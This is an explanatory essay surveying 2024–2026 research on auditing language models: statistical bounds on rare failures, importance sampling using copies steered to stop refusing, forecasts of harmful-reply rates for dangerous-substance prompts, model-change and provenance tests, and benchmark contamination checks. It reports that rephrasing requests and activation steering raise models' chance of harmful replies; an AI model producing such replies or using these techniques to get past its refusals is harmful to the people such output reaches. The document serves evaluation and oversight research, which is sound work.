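An auditor sends a model 3,000 prompts and finds nothing wrong with any reply. If the model fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.001. The auditor can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. For n clean replies, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, because −log 0.05 is close to 3. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, one failure in 1,000 would mean 2.5 million failures a day. One in a million would mean 2,500 a day, and ruling out that rate would take about three million clean replies.

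The bound holds only if the test prompts come from the same mix as real use and the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The auditor also has to choose n in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until they get 3,000 clean replies in a row will eventually get them from almost any model.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to fix n. It also bounds a slightly different quantity, the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure, because developers can often correct a failure once they have seen it. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If five kinds of failure have each appeared once in 2,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.25%.

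The new bound comes from imagining a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in a session is below some value u. The gambler starts with one unit of wealth. A session without such a failure multiplies it by 1 + λu, and a session with one multiplies it by 1 + λ(u − 1), where λ is a stake between 0 and 1. If the true chance is u or more, the bet is at best fair, so the gambler's wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If it does, the evaluator can reject u. With λ = 1 and no failures, the wealth after n sessions is (1 + u)ⁿ, which reaches 20 when u is about 3/n. The 3/n bound therefore stays valid however often the evaluator checks it, but a single failure would leave the gambler with almost nothing. Li and colleagues average over many stakes and starting times so that the bound can recover after a failure.

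On a set of real coding sessions, the paper's bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound, even one not corrected for repeated checks. The method needs only the model's outputs, a way to decide whether a failure is new, and a sample of tasks that represents real use. The sample is the hardest of these for an outside auditor to get, since the provider has one but the auditor usually doesn't.

### One reply per prompt

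Many safety tests take a single reply per prompt and so miss failures that a prompt triggers only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. They took one reply at temperature 0 and 10,000 at temperature 1, and had another model judge which replies were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply in one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
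|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce a figure of 63% for a model that never failed. Olmo's figure was 17.9%, so the false-alarm rate for its replies was probably at most about 1 in 50,000, but the rate may have been higher for other models' replies.

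The wording of a request can also change how likely a model is to give a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rephrasing raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. So if a model gives no harmful replies to one wording, that is only weak evidence that it will respond safely to another.

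### Estimating events too rare to sample

Importance sampling can reduce the number of replies needed to estimate a rare failure rate. The evaluator draws replies from a distribution q that makes failures common, and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the original model's probability for the reply x. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and an altered copy does so in half its replies. If every harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely from the copy, each one counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, and the average is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred replies from the copy would give a good estimate, while 500 from the original model would contain no failure 95% of the time.

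The estimate is unbiased, but a single run can be misleading. If the original model sometimes fails in a way that the copy almost never does, most runs will miss that failure and give an estimate that is too low, while the rare run that includes it will give one that is far too high.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the approach on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random prompts from eight artificial distributions and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model and computed the reference values from 4.3 billion random prompts.

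Two of the methods used importance sampling, which used the model's gradients to find prompts that favour the target token and then reweighted them. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activations. One of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. This turns n activations into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling performed best, followed by QLD. The simplest extrapolation, which assumes a normal distribution, was barely better than a constant guess.

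That ranking depends on the scoring rule. For a true probability p and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura-Saito loss, p/e − log(p/e) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A real evaluator could not fit this formula, because the evaluator is still trying to find the true probabilities.

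Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without the adjustment, and the importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens. They propose a proper loss that stays finite at zero:

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e

The small constant ε prevents the infinity, and α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura-Saito loss, and α = 1.5 gives the same penalty to an estimate ten times too high as to one ten times too low.

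The paper also introduces an estimator that raises a threshold in steps, keeps the activations that pass, and multiplies together the fractions that pass at each step. If a tenth pass at each of five thresholds, the estimate is 10⁻⁵. With α = 1.5, this method beat QLD on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With α = 2, QLD did better because QLD tends to overestimate. An auditor who worries more about missed failures than false alarms has reason to prefer the α = 2 ranking.

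In newer work, Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a rare reply to a fixed prompt using an unsafe copy of the model. They make the copy by adding to the model's activations a vector that makes refusals less likely. They then bring it closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities or switching to the original after the first few tokens. Estimates from 1,000 of these replies per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But 10,000 ordinary replies contain only about one failure when the probability is 1 in 10,000, so they can't confirm the much smaller estimates that the method also produces, such as 5 × 10⁻¹².

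Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate an event's probability by training a copy of the model to produce the event while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original. They tested more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. When the event was the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at probabilities below 10⁻⁷, including the training of the copy. On the smaller model, 128 samples per estimate gave errors within about 1.2 orders of magnitude in 95% of runs, so an event with a true probability of 10⁻⁸ might be estimated at anywhere from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to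 compare two similar models.

Liu and colleagues avoid making a copy. They start many replies at once, pause at intervals, and group the partial replies by their apparent chance of leading to the event. They generate more continuations from promising groups and give each one a smaller weight, so a group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased no matter how they form the groups.

The grouping determines whether the method helps. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. Grouping first by the model's hidden states and later by a toxicity score made the method about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone made it 0.38 times as efficient, so an evaluator without access to hidden states would have done better with plain sampling. The better version still had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ between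 runs, which is larger than the probability it was estimating. The reference value was also imprecise because it was based on about 13 toxic stories in a million.

All of these methods need more than the model's text. Importance sampling needs the original model's probability for each reply, and every version described here also uses gradients, activations or weights. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for a version that needs only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's reply.

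### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Because this risk differs enormously between prompts, they use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set of prompts.

The prediction assumes that −log₁₀ of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The negative log has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. It should then fall to 2.67 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, a probability of about 0.002, and the riskiest in 100,000 should have a probability of about 0.017.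 Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect this pattern under fairly general conditions.

The main tests used prompts that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the sampled prompts instead of the riskiest ten.

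Most of these tests used the log probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. This leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions, so it measures relative risk more than it estimates the failure rate. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for telling keywords. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably because the probabilities were much higher. An outsider could repeat that version with text alone, but would need a million replies or more.

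None of the tests covered a change in the kind of prompts people send, which an attacker who learns from earlier attempts would cause. Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecast with their importance sampling estimates and report accurate predictions for unseen prompts. However, they split 7,725 rephrased requests at random, so nearly all the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the first set.

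In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives extreme replies, using only prompts and replies. They generate prompts from a list of random numbers, which they convert into tokens using a small open model. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme replies, make small changes to the underlying numbers, and repeat with a higher threshold. The product of the shares that pass each threshold is their estimate. They report estimates from as few as 200 replies, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

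For this to work, the behaviour has to come in degrees, so that some replies are closer to the event than others. Eshra and colleagues tested two behaviours, very long replies and repetitive ones, but tested the two commercial models only for very long replies. They say their probabilities apply to the artificial prompts and are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The probabilities can help a customer compare models on the same artificial prompts, but they can't replace the 3/n bound on real prompts.

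### Has the provider changed the model?

An audit of one model is weak evidence about the model a provider later replaces it with. To detect a replacement, a customer can save replies to a fixed set of prompts and later compare them with new replies to the same prompts. This is a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

With text alone, the number of replies the customer needs to detect a change depends on how much the answers shift. Suppose the model used to say yes to a certain question 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a change, with a false alarm rate of 5%, the customer needs about 30 replies from before the change and 30 from after if the model now says yes 90% of the time, about 350 of each if it says yes 70% of the time, and about 9,300 of each if it says yes 62% of the time.

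Using many prompts protects against choosing one on which the two models happen to agree, but it can require far more replies. Consider a change that raises the share of yes answers from 60% to 70% on half the prompts and lowers it from 70% to 60% on the other half, leaving the overall average the same. If the customer collected two replies to each prompt before the change and two after, they could compare how often replies match within each period and between periods. Detecting the change this way would take about 13,000 prompts, or 52,000 replies, compared with 700 replies to a single prompt. A moderate number of prompts with many replies each is usually a better design.

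Long replies almost never match exactly, so the test needs a measure of similarity between texts. One test that can use such a measure is based on the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance underlying kernel scores. The customer can shuffle the "before" and "after" labels many times and recompute the discrepancy each time to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

The test needs far fewer requests when log probabilities are available. For a fixed prompt, the first token's probability is the same each time, apart from small computational differences. A change from 0.60 to 0.70 moves the log probability by 0.15. If the log probability normally varies by about 0.02 between requests, one request before the change and one after are enough to detect it. The customer has to measure that normal variation first, because new hardware or a software update can also shift the log probability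 slightly. The test can easily be sensitive enough to detect changes that no user would notice, so a customer who detects a change still has to repeat the original evaluation to find out whether it matters.

Frequent checking adds false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run daily, will produce about 18 false alarms a year even if the provider changes nothing.

A related question is whether a provider has built its model on someone else's. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) tests for this using the fact that language models memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model's probabilities should not depend on the order of another developer's training run, whereas a modified copy gives higher probability to examples that came late in that run.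 The test measures the correlation between examples' log probabilities under the suspect model and their positions in the original training order.

Researchers tried this test on more than 40 modified versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, if the models were unrelated, the chance of such a strong correlation would be at most about one in 100 million. When evaluators have only text from the suspect model, they can use a version of the test that counts phrases the text shares with early and late training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another version needs only a few hundred tokens, but requires retraining the last part of the original model several times on reshuffled data.

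All three versions need the original training order, which an outside auditor rarely has for a commercial model. Comparing the two models' answers is not a safe substitute. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its modified copy.

### Test questions in the training data

A model that saw a benchmark's questions in training may score well without being able to answer similar new ones. Models tend to give higher probability to text they trained on, so a high probability can indicate this *contamination*. But it may also mean that the text is easy to predict. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce this problem in their test by subtracting the log probability that an unrelated model gives to the same text.

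Evaluators can run a cleaner test for contamination if a benchmark's questions were shuffled before publication. The evaluator computes the log probability the model assigns to the file in its published order and in 99 other random orders. If the model never saw the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest value, no matter how easy the questions are. The test can miss contamination if the training data contained the questions separately or in a different order.

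Both tests need the log probability of text that the evaluator supplies, but commercial interfaces return log probabilities only for text the model generates, if at all. Without access to these values, the evaluator can still give the model the first half of a question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. A long exact match is strong evidence that the model was trained on the question, if the ending is hard to guess. Failure to match is only weak evidence that it wasn't, since training on a question can improve a model's score even if the model can't recite it.

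The evaluator can also compare accuracy on published questions with accuracy on new ones. If the true accuracies are 80% and 70%, about 290 questions of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. But a gap may arise because the new questions are harder. An evaluator can reduce this risk by writing all the questions together and choosing at random which to publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe a similar method by Maini and colleagues, which compares a model's performance on training data with its performance on held-out data from the same source. That method works only while the held-out data stay private, because a developer can remove the gap by training on both.

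### What access would help

Legal duties to document a model don't necessarily give outsiders the numbers these tests need. Lucas and colleagues summarise these requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Articles 9 and 11 require continuous risk assessment and documentation of evaluation metrics and results. Article 13 requires outputs that the intended users can interpret, and Article 14 requires oversight by people who understand the system's capabilities and limits. A provider could document every metric it used without giving an auditor any log probabilities.

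Developers can use much more information to test their own models than outsiders can. Most of the researchers behind the forecasts from risky prompts worked at Anthropic, and they read output probabilities from Claude models and their underlying base models. Outsiders can't get these probabilities through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface. OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave in conversations that resemble real use. Eshra and colleagues point out that even this method loses precision when failures are very rare, so developers also have reason to want better estimates.

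Outside evaluators would probably benefit most if the interface also returned the log probability of text they supply. They could then run the contamination tests, detect model changes cheaply and make forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. They could also try importance sampling, drawing replies from an open model and reweighting them by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, although the weights might vary too much to be useful unless the models were similar. For a reasoning model, the interface would have to score the reasoning together with the answer.

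Providers have reasons to refuse evaluators extra access. Token probabilities make a model easier to copy, and weights make copying trivial. The best importance sampling methods also begin by building a version of the model that readily gives harmful replies, which a provider may reasonably want to keep from outsiders. Extra access also costs money to run and secure. Some evaluators have confidentiality problems too. Lucas and colleagues explain that EU data protection law requires a formal agreement before an evaluator sends personal data, such as patient records, to an outside company for processing.

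As an intermediate arrangement, the provider can compute an agreed score under supervision. The evaluator chooses the questions and the scoring rule, and the provider runs the model on its own machines and shares only the scores. An evaluator can learn far less about a model from a few hundred scores than from unlimited access to its token probabilities. If the model answers without reasoning, scoring a supplied answer also takes little compute, because it requires only one pass.

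The evaluator can check such a score with text alone if the answers are short. Suppose the provider reports the log probability of the correct answer to each of several thousand questions. The evaluator picks 400 of the questions at random and estimates the same log probabilities by inverse binomial sampling, drawing replies from the public model until the correct answer appears. The average difference between the reported and estimated values has a standard error of at most 0.064. If the provider overstated the average log score by 0.2, the difference would be about three standard errors. The same check would help reveal whether the provider had scored a different model from the one customers use.

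The provider could estimate rare failures in the same way, making the unsafe copy itself and reporting only the result. Suppose it reports that a certain prompt produces a dangerous reply once in 10,000 tries. The evaluator takes 3,000 replies from the public model and challenges the report if two or more are dangerous. The evaluator would then challenge a correct report 4% of the time. The chance of a challenge rises to 80% if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, but only to 12% if it is 2 in 10,000, so the check can catch a tenfold understatement but will usually miss a twofold one.

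Supervision also has to cover the questions, because a provider that has seen them could train on them. The evaluator should either use each question once or have the provider run the model on an isolated machine from which staff can't copy the questions.
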